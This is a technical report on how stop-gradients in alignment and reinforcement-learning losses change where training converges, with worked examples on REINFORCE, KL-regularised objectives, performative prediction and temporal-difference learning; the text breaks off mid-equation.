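# How Stop-Gradients in Alignment Losses Change What Training Converges To

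## What a stop-gradient does to a training update

A stop-gradient, also called detaching, is an instruction in neural network training software to treat a computed number as a constant, ignoring how it depends on the network's parameters. The losses used to fine-tune language models contain many stop-gradients because they use many quantities that come from the model itself, such as the probability it gave its own response, an estimate of how well that response will do, and sometimes a grade the model awarded. These quantities change when the parameters change, and a stop-gradient makes the update ignore that change. Sometimes this affects only the amount of noise in the updates. In other cases, training converges to a different model from the one the written objective describes, or doesn't converge at all. Telling these cases apart takes some ideas from reinforcement learning, most of which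 need only a few lines of calculus.

### Language models as policies

A language model with parameters θ takes a prompt x and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response y, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a rule that chooses actions with given probabilities is called a policy, so the model is a policy when viewed as a distribution over responses. The formulas below omit the prompt when it is fixed.

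In reward-based fine-tuning, as Lambert describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy generates responses to prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts θ to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty usually discourages the policy from moving far from a reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.

Preference-based fine-tuning starts from pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other. One can fit a reward model to the pairs and then proceed as above. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly, with the loss

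−log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, σ the logistic function and β a positive constant. Lowering the loss raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, each measured against its probability under the reference policy.

### What sg(x) does to automatic differentiation

Both kinds of training move θ in small steps along a gradient, which software computes by automatic differentiation. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, 2015) describes this as a family of techniques for evaluating the derivatives of functions written as computer programs, more general than backpropagation. Usually, the software records each operation as the program runs, then works backwards through the record, multiplying derivatives according to the chain rule.

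The operation sg(x) cuts the record at x. The documentation of JAX, a numerical library from Google, defines it as the identity function when the program runs and as a constant when the library differentiates. PyTorch, the other library in wide use, calls it `detach`. Three lines are enough to see the effect:

```python
x = torch.tensor(3.0, requires_grad=True)
y = x.detach() * x    # the value is 9
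y.backward()          # x.grad is 3
```

Without the `detach`, y would be x² and its derivative at 3 would be 6. With a `detach` on both factors, the derivative would be 0. All three versions print the same value, 9, so a plot of the loss cannot show which version the code uses.

Many stop-gradients never appear in the code by name. In *Lecture 4* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert lists what a typical training loop computes once, when the model generates its responses, and then stores: the rewards, the reference policy's log-probabilities, and the policy's own log-probabilities at that time. At each step, the loop recomputes only the current log-probabilities and value estimates. The stored numbers carry no record of how they were computed, so they act as constants with or without a call to `detach`.

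An update computed with a stop-gradient may not be the gradient of any function. JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* guide gives the example of a standard rule for learning value estimates. The rule is not the gradient of any loss, but a programmer can write it as the derivative of a "pseudo loss" by applying a stop-gradient to one part. To find where training with such a loss converges, one has to look for where the updates stop rather than where the loss has its minimum.

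### Two paths from the parameters to the score

Suppose the policy generates a response y, the response receives a score f(y, θ), and the aim is to raise the expected score

J(θ) = E[f(y, θ)] = Σ_y π(y) f(y, θ)

The parameters enter twice. They decide which responses the policy tends to generate, and they may also enter the score. The product rule separates the two:

∇J = Σ_y f(y, θ) ∇π(y) + Σ_y π(y) ∇f(y, θ)

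Since ∇π = π ∇log π, both sums are averages over the policy's own responses:

∇J = E[ f(y, θ) ∇log π(y) ] + E[ ∇f(y, θ) ]

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) call these the score-function term and the pathwise term in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*. This report uses "sampling term" and "direct term" respectively, because those names are easier to keep apart. The sum of the two terms is the full gradient. A detached update is the expected step with the stop-gradients in place, and the dropped term is the full gradient minus the detached update.

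A small example from Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, has both terms. A coin lands heads with probability θ. Heads scores 1 − θ and tails scores 1 + θ, so the expected score is

J = θ(1 − θ) + (1 − θ)(1 + θ) = 1 + θ − 2θ²

The sampling term is (1 − θ) − (1 + θ) = −2θ. The direct term is −θ + (1 − θ) = 1 − 2θ. Their sum, 1 − 4θ, is the derivative of J.

Gradient ascent with the full gradient converges to θ = 1/4, where J reaches its maximum of 1.125. If a programmer detaches the score, only −2θ remains, and θ falls to 0. If the programmer instead differentiates the score and ignores the sampling, only 1 − 2θ remains, and θ goes to 1/2. J is 1 at both of those points. Both shortcuts change where training converges, without adding noise or slowing it down.

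A fixed point is a parameter setting where the expected update is zero. It is stable if training that starts nearby returns to it. In the coin example with the full gradient and step size α, each step multiplies a small displacement from 1/4 by 1 − 4α, so the displacement shrinks toward zero if α is below 1/2. If the sign of the update were reversed, the factor would be 1 + 4α, and training would move away from the same fixed point however small the step size.

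### REINFORCE and the zero-mean identity

When the reward comes from outside the model, as R(y), there is no direct term, and what remains is

∇J = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y) ]

This is the REINFORCE gradient, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. To estimate it, one draws a response, scores it, and multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by the score. This requires the reward's value but not its derivative, so the reward can come from a person or from a program that checks an answer. The method also works for text, which is made of discrete tokens that derivatives can't pass through. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is too. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that this is close to ordinary supervised learning. The update raises the log-probability of weighted example outputs, but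 the model being trained wrote the examples.

Almost everything about harmless stop-gradients follows from one fact about ∇log π, which is that its average under π is zero:

E[∇log π(y)] = Σ_y π(y) ∇π(y)/π(y) = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ_y π(y) = ∇1 = 0

Response probabilities sum to one, so a parameter change that raises some of them must lower others by the same total. The same is true of next-token probabilities given a fixed prefix. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses this to show that the next token's ∇log π also averages to zero, so any multiplier that the prefix already determines contributes nothing on average.

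Two conditions are easy to miss. The averaged responses must come from the same policy whose log-probability we differentiate, and the multiplier must not vary with the response. Samples from an older policy violate the first condition.

### A loss with the right gradient and the wrong value

To get the REINFORCE gradient out of an automatic-differentiation library, programmers hand it the loss

L = −sg(R(y)) · log π(y)

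The library treats R as a constant and returns −R ∇log π, whose average is −∇J, so descending on L climbs J. But the value of L is a poor measure of progress. Take two possible responses with rewards 1 and 0, and let p be the probability of the good one. The expected reward is p. The average of L is −p log p, which rises from 0 to about 0.37 as p goes from 0 to 0.37, then falls back to 0 as p approaches 1. If a run starts at p = 0.1 and improves steadily, its average loss will rise until p reaches about 0.37. Minimizing −p log p directly would push p down whenever it was below 0.37. The library avoids this only because the responses are sampled outside the part of the program that it differentiates.

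A loss of this kind is a surrogate loss: a function written for the sake of its derivative. Schulman and colleagues proved a general version for programs that mix random and deterministic steps. For a single response and a score to maximise, the surrogate objective is

sg(f) · log π + f

The first part produces the sampling term and the second produces the direct term. The stop-gradient keeps the gradient correct by preventing the library from adding log π · ∇f, which belongs to neither term. *Storchastic* (2021), a framework for differentiating programs with random steps, calls the operation necessary for defining surrogate losses. If R is a plain number from an external grader, the stop-gradient does nothing because there is no path to cut, but it matters once part of the reward comes from the policy.

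The surrogate gives the correct derivative only when differentiated once. In the coin example, Foerster and colleagues show that applying the recipe twice gives a second derivative of −2 instead of the true −4, because the detached copy of f no longer depends on θ. They fix this by multiplying f by exp(log π − sg(log π)). This factor always equals 1, and its derivative is ∇log π, so the product has the right value and derivatives of every order. Methods that differentiate through a training step need this correction, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't because it takes only first derivatives.

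### Changes that affect only the variance

A gradient estimate computed from sampled responses varies from batch to batch. Its bias is the difference between its average and the gradient it should estimate, and its variance is its spread around that average. Sampling more responses reduces the variance but generally does not remove the bias.

A baseline is a number b subtracted from the reward before the multiplication. If b does not depend on the sampled response, the zero-mean identity gives

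E[(R − b) ∇log π] = E[R ∇log π] − b · E[∇log π] = E[R ∇log π]

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward R can greatly reduce the variance of the update. Suppose two equally likely responses earn rewards of 11 and 10, and θ is the log-odds of the better one. Then ∇log π is +0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the other. Without a baseline, a single sample gives an update of either 5.5 or −5, with an average of 0.25. With a baseline of 10.5, either response gives an update of 0.25. The quantity R − b is called an advantage, and it measures how much better a response did than the baseline.

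The baseline may depend on the prompt, and even on the policy's own parameters, as long as the loss treats it as a constant. Without a stop-gradient on the baseline b(θ), the gradient of −(R − b(θ)) log π would include an extra term, log π · ∇b(θ). Its average is −H ∇b(θ), where H is the policy's entropy, and this is not zero in general. A common baseline that needs no extra network is the leave-one-out average. The policy generates K responses to the same prompt, and each response's baseline is the mean reward of the other K − 1. Including a response's own reward in the mean makes the baseline depend on that response, but as Lambert works out, this only scales every advantage by (K − 1)/K. Also dividing by the group's standard deviation, another common choice, has its own effects on the objective.

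The other harmless case is less obvious because the dropped path does exist. To keep the policy near π_ref, the usual reward subtracts a penalty proportional to the log-ratio, log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Rafailov and colleagues write this reward as r(y) − β(log π(y) − log π_ref(y)). It contains the policy, so it has a direct term, −β E[∇log π], but this term is zero. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reaches the same result by differentiating the whole expression, where the extra path appears as a "+1" added to the log-ratio. Removing the +1 doesn't change the expected gradient, though it can change the variance in a finite sample. One can therefore detach the log-ratio and treat it as part of the reward.

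This exemption holds only because log π enters the score linearly. If the penalty were the square of the log-ratio instead, the direct term would be proportional to 2 E[log(π/π_ref) ∇log π], which is zero only in special cases. The identity also does not make the sampling term safe to drop. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that differentiating a sampled log-ratio directly, without the sampling term, adds only zero-mean noise and no pull towards π_ref, so it matters a good deal whether the penalty is in the reward or in the loss. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) trains a model with a penalty for departing from a teacher model. It deliberately omits a sampling term, the effect of the policy's choices on which text incurs the penalty, because that term has high variance, and it states that the resulting update optimises a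 modified objective.

A change that leaves the expected gradient the same can still change what training converges to. A policy that puts all its probability on one response is a fixed point of REINFORCE, even if the response is bad, because it never samples another. Noise in the updates can push training to such a point. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) studied this with the natural policy gradient, which rescales the steps and moves much further when a rare action is sampled. Its simplest problem has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. Between 5% and 22% of 100 runs locked onto the worse action with a baseline of −1, depending on the step size. With any fixed baseline between 0 and 1, the update favours the better action whichever one is sampled. The paper also gives a three-action problem in which training can get stuck with the lowest-variance baseline, while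 another baseline with higher variance leads to the best policy with probability 1.

A follow-up, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), proved that subtracting the policy's expected reward makes the natural gradient converge to the best policy. The paper attributes this to less aggressive steps, since the variance is unbounded with or without the baseline. Both results concern small decision problems and an optimiser that exaggerates rare events. Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result for the ordinary gradient in the two-action case. The claim that "only the variance changes" is therefore safe for the expected update, but somewhat less safe for where a noisy run ends.

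### The policy that KL-regularised training aims at

To say that a shortcut moves the result of training, one needs to know where training should have ended. For the usual objective there is an exact answer. It involves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which depends on the order of the two:

Reverse KL: KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

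Forward KL: KL(π_ref‖π) = Σ_y π_ref(y) log[π_ref(y)/π(y)]

Both are zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise, but the forward KL penalizes π much more heavily for dropping a response that π_ref produces. Suppose π_ref gives two responses probability 0.5 each. If π moves to 0.9 and 0.1, the reverse KL is 0.37 and the forward KL is 0.51. If π gives the second response zero probability, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while the forward KL becomes infinite. Names vary between papers, and Tang and Munos use "reverse" for KL(π_ref‖π).

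The KL-regularised objective is expected reward minus a reverse-KL penalty of strength β:

maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Its solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work and build their method on, is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The optimal policy keeps the reference policy's probabilities and tilts them towards reward, more sharply when β is small. To see why, solve the formula for the reward, r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, and put that back into the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel and leave

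β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first part does not depend on π. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at π = π*.

We can also find π* as a fixed point of the expected update. At π*, the reward minus the penalty, r(y) − β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)], equals β log Z for every response. The expected update is then zero, because it equals β log Z times the average of ∇log π, which is zero. Updates from single samples still change the parameters unless the baseline equals β log Z, which makes every sampled update zero.

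With two responses, rewards 1 and 0, and an even reference policy, the stability is easy to check. Let θ again be the log-odds of the better response and p its probability. The log-ratios of the two responses differ by exactly θ, and the expected update works out as

p(1 − p)(1 − βθ)

The update to θ is positive when θ is below 1/β and negative when θ is above it, so with small enough steps training converges to θ = 1/β from either side. The better response ends up with probability 0.73 when β = 1 and 0.88 when β = 0.5.

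## A test for whether the dropped term moves the fixed point

In the coin example, a few lines of algebra showed where training with each shortcut would converge. The same algebra works for any loss with a stop-gradient, as long as the notation separates the parameters the software differentiates from those it treats as constants.

### A loss with two arguments

We can write the loss as L(θ, φ), where φ is a copy of the parameters that always equals θ and replaces it wherever the code has a stop-gradient. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) defines the operation by labeling each occurrence of the parameters as differentiated or stopped, then varying only the differentiated ones. Data that the model generated before the program evaluated the loss also counts as depending on φ, because the software can't trace it back to the parameters.

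Let ∂₁L be the derivative with respect to θ and ∂₂L the derivative with respect to φ, both taken at φ = θ. The stated objective is L(θ, θ), whose gradient is ∂₁L + ∂₂L by the chain rule. With the stop-gradient, training steps along −∂₁L, so the dropped term is ∂₂L.

Suppose the detached update has a fixed point θ*. Since ∂₁L is zero there, the gradient of the stated objective at θ* equals the dropped term. If the dropped term is also zero at θ*, then θ* is a stationary point of the objective too. Otherwise, the stop-gradient has moved the solution. The test depends only on the dropped term's value at θ*, so a term that is large for most of a run may leave the solution in place if it vanishes at the end, while a term that is small throughout can still shift the result.

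Training may not reach θ* if the fixed point is unstable. Because φ moves with θ, the derivative of ∂₁L with respect to θ is ∂₁₁L + ∂₁₂L. The first term is the curvature of the loss with the copy held still, and the second is the effect of the copy's movement on the gradient. With one parameter and small steps, the fixed point is stable if the sum is positive. With many parameters, the sum is a matrix, and every eigenvalue must have a positive real part.

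A one-parameter loss is enough to see most of what can happen:

L(θ, φ) = ½(θ − aφ − 1)² + ½cθ²

The first part pulls θ towards a target, aφ + 1, that itself depends on θ. The second part pulls θ towards zero with strength c. The two derivatives are

∂₁L = (1 − a + c)θ − 1

∂₂L = −a[(1 − a)θ − 1]

The detached update stops at θ = 1/(1 − a + c), and the full gradient is zero at θ = (1 − a)/((1 − a)² + c).

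| a | c | Detached fixed point | Slope there | Dropped term there | Full-gradient fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 | 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.4 |

### A dropped term that is zero everywhere

If the dropped term averages to zero at every θ, the stop-gradient doesn't change the expected path of training or where it ends. In the example, this happens only when a = 0, and then there is nothing to detach. A less trivial case is the log-ratio in the KL-penalised reward, where detaching drops only a multiple of E[∇log π]. That expectation is zero for every policy, so we know the endpoint is unchanged without having to compute it.

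### The same fixed point with different stability

When c = 0, the dropped term is −a times the error θ − aθ − 1, so it is zero at the solution, where the error is zero. Squared-error losses typically work this way because the dropped term contains the error as a factor. If training can bring every error to exactly zero, that solution is a fixed point with or without the stop-gradient.

For a = 0.5, both methods converge to 2. The detached update gets there faster, because its slope is 0.5 and the slope of the full gradient is 0.25.

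For a = 2, both methods have their fixed point at −1, but only the full gradient converges to it. If θ starts at −0.9, the target is 2 × (−0.9) + 1 = −0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the detached update raises θ slightly, which raises the target by twice as much. Each detached update multiplies the distance from −1 by 1.1, so θ is about 10.7 after 50 steps. The full gradient multiplies that distance by 0.9 at each step, so θ is within 0.001 of −1 by then. A smaller step size slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it.

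### When the fixed point moves

For a = 0.5 and c = 1, the pull towards zero keeps θ from reaching its target, so the error at the solution isn't zero. The detached update converges to 0.667, where the stated objective is 0.444. The full gradient converges to 0.4, where the objective is 0.400. The two updates have opposite signs between those points. A detached run that starts at θ = 0 lowers the objective from 0.5 to 0.4, then raises it to 0.444.

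The size of the shift is the dropped term divided by the curvature of the stated objective. Here that is 0.333/1.25 = 0.267, the distance from 0.667 to 0.4. The division is exact because this objective is quadratic, and it is approximate for objectives that aren't. To apply the test to a real run, one can compute the gradient with and without the `detach` on the same batches near the end of training, then compare the averages over many batches. If the stopped path runs through sampling, removing the `detach` won't restore it, so one has to add the sampling term by hand.

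Some guarantees only require the dropped term to be small relative to the gradient. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives such a guarantee for a supervised fine-tuning method that scales parts of the network's computation with learned gates and detaches the gates' inputs. It defines the stopped-gradient error as the implemented direction minus the complete one, and guarantees improvement if this error and the other errors together stay below a fixed fraction of the gradient of the task's value. That gradient shrinks to zero at an optimum, so the condition must fail nearby unless the errors shrink too. The guarantee can therefore show that a detached update makes progress early on, but not where the update will stop.

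The moved fixed point is sometimes the one that people want. Suppose the target in the example is yφ + 1, where y is random with mean 0.5 and variance 1, and c = 0. The detached update responds only to the average target and converges to 2, the value that equals its own average target. The stated objective averages the squared error over y and comes out, after expanding the square, as

½(0.5θ − 1)² + ½θ²

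This is the objective from the a = 0.5, c = 1 row, with the variance of y in place of c. Training with the full gradient therefore converges to 0.4, which makes the target less variable but the average wrong.

Shen and colleagues prove a general version for squared-error losses in which the prediction appears once outside the stop-gradient and the target depends linearly on the noisy data, apart from a constant. For these losses, the fixed points are exactly the functions that equal their own average target. They apply the result to MeanFlow, a loss for training image generators that turn noise into a picture in very few steps. The correct generator is the only fixed point with the stop-gradient, and it isn't a fixed point without it. The theorem assumes a model that can represent any function, so a real network may converge to a slightly different solution.

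*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) finds a similar pattern in networks trained to produce similar vectors for related inputs. Such a network can meet this goal trivially by giving every input the same vector, which researchers call collapse. The paper's model has fixed points that avoid collapse when training uses a stop-gradient. Removing the stop-gradient adds gradient terms that rule out these fixed points, except in a limiting case.

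Two versions of a loss can have the same fixed point but give different results in practice. Shen and colleagues trained generators on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and scored them by FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better). They compared several placements of the stop-gradient in two losses related to MeanFlow. In each loss, the correct generator is the fixed point both without a stop-gradient and with the placement they proposed. For the first loss, with 100 sampling steps, FID was 4.9 without a stop-gradient and 2.8 with their placement, which also needed about half the memory. For the second, with one sampling step, FID was 291.9 without a stop-gradient and 47.6 with their placement. An older placement, whose fixed points are unknown, scored 25.3 on the same one-step test.

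### Updates that are not the gradient of any function

With one parameter, every continuous update is the derivative of some function, which can be found by integrating. With two or more, an update may not be the gradient of any function. If an update (F₁, F₂) is the gradient of a smooth function, then ∂F₁/∂θ₂ must equal ∂F₂/∂θ₁, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The Jacobian, the matrix of the update's derivatives, must therefore be symmetric. The detached update's Jacobian is the sum of the curvature term ∂₁₁L, which is symmetric, and ∂₁₂L, which need not be.

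To see what this allows, extend the example to two parameters with c = 0. Let the target for θ₁ be 1 − φ₂ and the target for θ₂ be 1 + φ₁. The detached step is proportional to

(1 − θ₁ − θ₂, 1 + θ₁ − θ₂)

The first component falls as θ₂ rises, while the second rises with θ₁ at the same rate, so no function has this gradient. Training still converges, spiralling in to (0, 1), where both parameters equal their targets.

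Adding each parameter's own value to its target gives 1 + φ₁ − φ₂ and 1 + φ₁ + φ₂. The step becomes (1 − θ₂, 1 + θ₁), which is always at right angles to the line from θ to the fixed point at (−1, 1). Training therefore spirals slowly outward around that point, and each step of size α multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + α²). Descending the full gradient of the same loss leads straight to (−1, 1).

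An update with an asymmetric Jacobian can therefore converge, circle or escape, depending on the eigenvalues. Gradient descent lowers its objective at every small enough step, but an asymmetric update isn't guaranteed to keep lowering any quantity. In the first of these two examples, the distance to (0, 1) does keep falling, but in the second the distance to the fixed point grows. The standard convergence theorems for gradient descent don't apply, so each method needs its own proof. For MeanFlow and three related losses, Shen and colleagues show that none of the four updates is the gradient of any smooth objective, and prove that all four converge to the correct generator in the idealised setting. For three of them, the proof assumes that an earlier phase of training has already finished perfectly.

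### Models that change the data they learn from

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied the same two-argument structure in a different setting, where using a model changes the data for its next round of training. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let D(φ) be the distribution of the data when model φ is in use, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a data point z. Then

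L(θ, φ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(φ)

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data it causes, so that retraining on those data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it minimises L(θ, θ), which includes its effect on the data. *Performative Prediction*, a later survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes two ways to get a low loss: learning, which fits the model to the current data, and steering, which moves the data to where prediction is easier. The dropped term is the incentive to steer. Perdomo and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning is an instance of this setting, because the policy determines which actions and situations appear in the data.

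The paper's first example is a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. A feature x is +1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. Under squared loss, the stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal point is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the stable point is θ = 0.267, and for x = +1 the model predicts 0.77, which is the true probability. At the optimal point, θ = 0.4, and the model predicts 0.9 when the true probability is 0.8. The exaggeration lowers the average loss from 0.179 to 0.170 because it makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. Some people use stop-gradients deliberately to remove this kind of incentive.

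The central theorem gives a condition under which repeated retraining converges to a stable point. It depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change. A parameter change of size δ moves the distribution by at most εδ, measured by earth mover's distance, the average distance one must carry probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness k limits how much the gradient of the loss changes per unit of movement in a data point.
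- The curvature m is a lower limit on how strongly the loss curves upwards in θ.

Most papers write β and γ for k and m. A change of size δ in the deployed model moves the data by at most εδ, which moves the gradient by at most kεδ, which moves the minimum by at most kεδ/m. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εk/m, and retraining converges if

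εk/m < 1

The one-parameter example fits this exactly. The data point is aφ + 1, so ε = |a|, k = 1 and m = 1 + c. With a = 0.5 and c = 0, retraining from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and converges to 2. With a = 2 and c = 0, it gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and keeps growing.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining may not converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions is violated. For example, suppose the loss is zθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and every data point z equals εθ. This loss has no curvature, so retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. A language model's loss doesn't have a positive minimum curvature in its parameters either, so the theorem explains what makes feedback unstable but doesn't guarantee that a particular run will converge.

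Gradient steps can converge to a fixed point that full retraining moves away from. For predictions of a single yes-or-no event, Treutlein and Hudson let f(p) be the true probability of the event after a prediction p. Repeated retraining converges locally to a fixed point if the derivative of f there is between −1 and 1. Gradient steps with a stop-gradient need only a derivative below 1, provided the steps are small. With a = −2 and c = 0 in the running example, each round of retraining lands on the other side of the fixed point at 1/3, twice as far away, while gradient steps with a step size below 2/3 converge to it. With a = 2, both methods diverge.

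Mixing in data that does not respond to the model weakens the feedback. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that this multiplies the factor εk/m by the share of the data that does respond. For a = 2, keeping 60% of the data fixed reduces the factor from 2 to 0.8, so retraining converges, though usually to a different point because the fixed data also affects the solution.

If εk/m is above 1, finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard, which is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this obstacle by randomising over the models produced during training. It proves that this mixture approaches stability however the data respond, provided the training algorithm has "no regret", meaning that its average loss on the data it saw approaches that of the best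 single model in hindsight. Gradient descent has this property for convex losses, a condition that again excludes neural networks in general. The result also applies to the mixture rather than to the last model, which is the one people usually deploy.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point lies within 2εK/m of the optimal one, where K bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. They also show that L(θ, θ) can be concave even when retraining converges. In that case the detached update converges to a stable point while gradient descent on the stated objective moves to the edge of the allowed range, the opposite of what happened with a = 2.

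### The discounted policy gradient

An update can behave as if it contained a stop-gradient even if no one wrote one. A well-known example arises in multi-step tasks, where the policy chooses an action in each state it visits. In a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Many algorithms use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γᵏ.

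To maximise the discounted reward from the start of an episode, the update at step t should be γᵗ times ∇log π times the expected discounted reward from that step on. Most implementations discount the later rewards but leave out the factor γᵗ. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) examined the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight omitted the factor, and only one of the accompanying papers mentioned it.

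Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s. Nota and Thomas show that the expected update without the factor equals

Σ_s d(s) ∇V(s)

Here d(s) is the probability of starting in s plus (1 − γ) times the expected number of later visits to s. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, adds that Σ_s d(s)V(s) equals the expected reward without discounting. In two-argument form, this undiscounted objective is Σ_s d_φ(s) V_θ(s). The common update detaches d_φ(s), so it drops the term for how the policy affects which states it visits.

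The proof that this update is not a gradient needs only two states. In the first, one action leads to the second state and the other ends the episode. In the second, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the better actions, with log-odds θ₁ and θ₂, and let p₁′ and p₂′ be their derivatives. The update is

(γ p₁′ p₂, p₁ p₂′)

The derivative of the first component with respect to θ₂ is γp₁′p₂′, and the derivative of the second with respect to θ₁ is p₁′p₂′. They differ whenever γ < 1, so the update is not the gradient of any function. In this task, however, both components are always positive, and training still converges to the best policy.

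In a second example from Nota and Thomas, training does lead to a bad policy. One parameter sets the probability p of choosing action A over action B in every state, and γ = 0, so each update considers only the immediate reward. In the first state, the reward is 1 for A and −1 for B. In the second state, A gives −2 but leads to a later reward of 100, while B gives 2 but leads to a later reward of −100. Always choosing A is best, with or without discounting. The first state contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p), so p falls towards zero. The policy approaches the lowest possible value of both objectives, −1 with discounting and −99 without. With only one parameter, this update is the gradient of a function, −2p, so the bad outcome comes from the dropped term rather than from asymmetry.

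The example uses an extreme discount factor. For a general discount factor γ, the update is (200γ − 2)p(1 − p), so any γ above 0.01 reverses the direction. Nota and Thomas warn that longer tasks can produce the same failure with γ at 0.99 or higher.

Nota's later paper treats the update as a biased approximation of the undiscounted gradient, with a bias of at most a constant times 1 − γ. If γ rises towards 1 at least as fast as the step size shrinks, the bias fades quickly enough for the usual guarantees of gradient ascent on the undiscounted reward to hold. Most practitioners keep γ fixed, in which case the paper bounds the bias but does not guarantee convergence.

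The damage in the second example also depends on the states sharing a parameter. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that when every state has its own parameters, the biased update still reaches the best policy, as long as episodes can start in any state. The weights d(s) then affect only how quickly the policy improves in each state. When states share parameters, improving the policy in one state can worsen it in another, and the weights determine which state takes priority. However, Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which correcting the weights by restoring the missing factor made PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, perform worse on some tasks. The experimenters attributed this to later steps, which help the network learn useful features but get almost no weight once the factor is restored.

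A language model uses the same parameters for every text, so the result for separate parameters doesn't apply. The choice of γ usually keeps the dropped term from moving the fixed point. Fine-tuning on responses normally sets γ to 1, which makes d(s) equal to the probability of starting in s. The policy doesn't affect that probability, so the dropped term is zero.

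## Value estimates trained towards their own predictions

Many policy gradient methods use a learned baseline, an estimate of V(s), the expected reward from state s onwards. We can train the estimate by waiting until the episode ends and fitting it to the total reward that followed each state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead updates the estimate after every step, using the reward for that step plus the estimate for the next state as the target. This bootstrapped target depends on the same parameters as the prediction, and the standard method detaches it.

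### The detached update and the residual gradient

If the policy moves from s to s′ and earns a reward r, the TD error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The detached update adds αδ∇V(s) to the parameters. In two-argument form, the loss is

L(θ, φ) = ½E[(r + γV_φ(s′) − V_θ(s))²]

and the dropped term is γE[δ∇V(s′)]. Researchers often call the detached method "semi-gradient" TD. In 1995 Leemon Baird proposed an alternative, the residual gradient, which also differentiates through the target and adds αδ[∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′)]. If the next state looks better than expected, detached TD raises V(s), while the residual gradient raises V(s) and lowers V(s′).

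The two methods are easiest to compare when the estimate is linear, V(s) = θ·x(s), where x(s) is a fixed list of numbers, called features, that describes the state. With x and x′ for the features of s and s′, the fixed-point equations are

Detached TD: E[x(x − γx′)ᵀ] θ = E[r x]

Residual gradient: E[(x − γx′)(x − γx′)ᵀ] θ = E[r(x − γx′)]

Loth and Preux's *A Unified View of TD Algorithms* derives detached TD and the residual gradient from the same list of TD errors. Detached TD multiplies each error by the current state's features x, while the residual gradient multiplies it by x − γx′. The residual gradient's update matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so small steps can't diverge. Detached TD's matrix need not be symmetric and can have negative eigenvalues.

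As with other squared-error losses, a θ that makes every error zero solves both equations, and it is the only solution if both matrices are invertible. Such a θ exists only if the features can represent the true values and the target is not random once s is known. If the next state is random, the true values make the TD error zero only on average. That is enough for detached TD but not for the residual gradient, because δ depends on which next state came up, so γE[δx′] is generally not zero.

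### When the full gradient finds the wrong values

Suppose every episode starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability and no reward. The episode then ends with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. There is no discounting, and each state has its own parameter. The correct values are 1 for B, 0 for C and 0.5 for A, and detached TD converges to them.

The expected squared TD error, summed over the two steps of an episode, is

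½(V(B) − V(A))² + ½(V(C) − V(A))² + ½(1 − V(B))² + ½V(C)²

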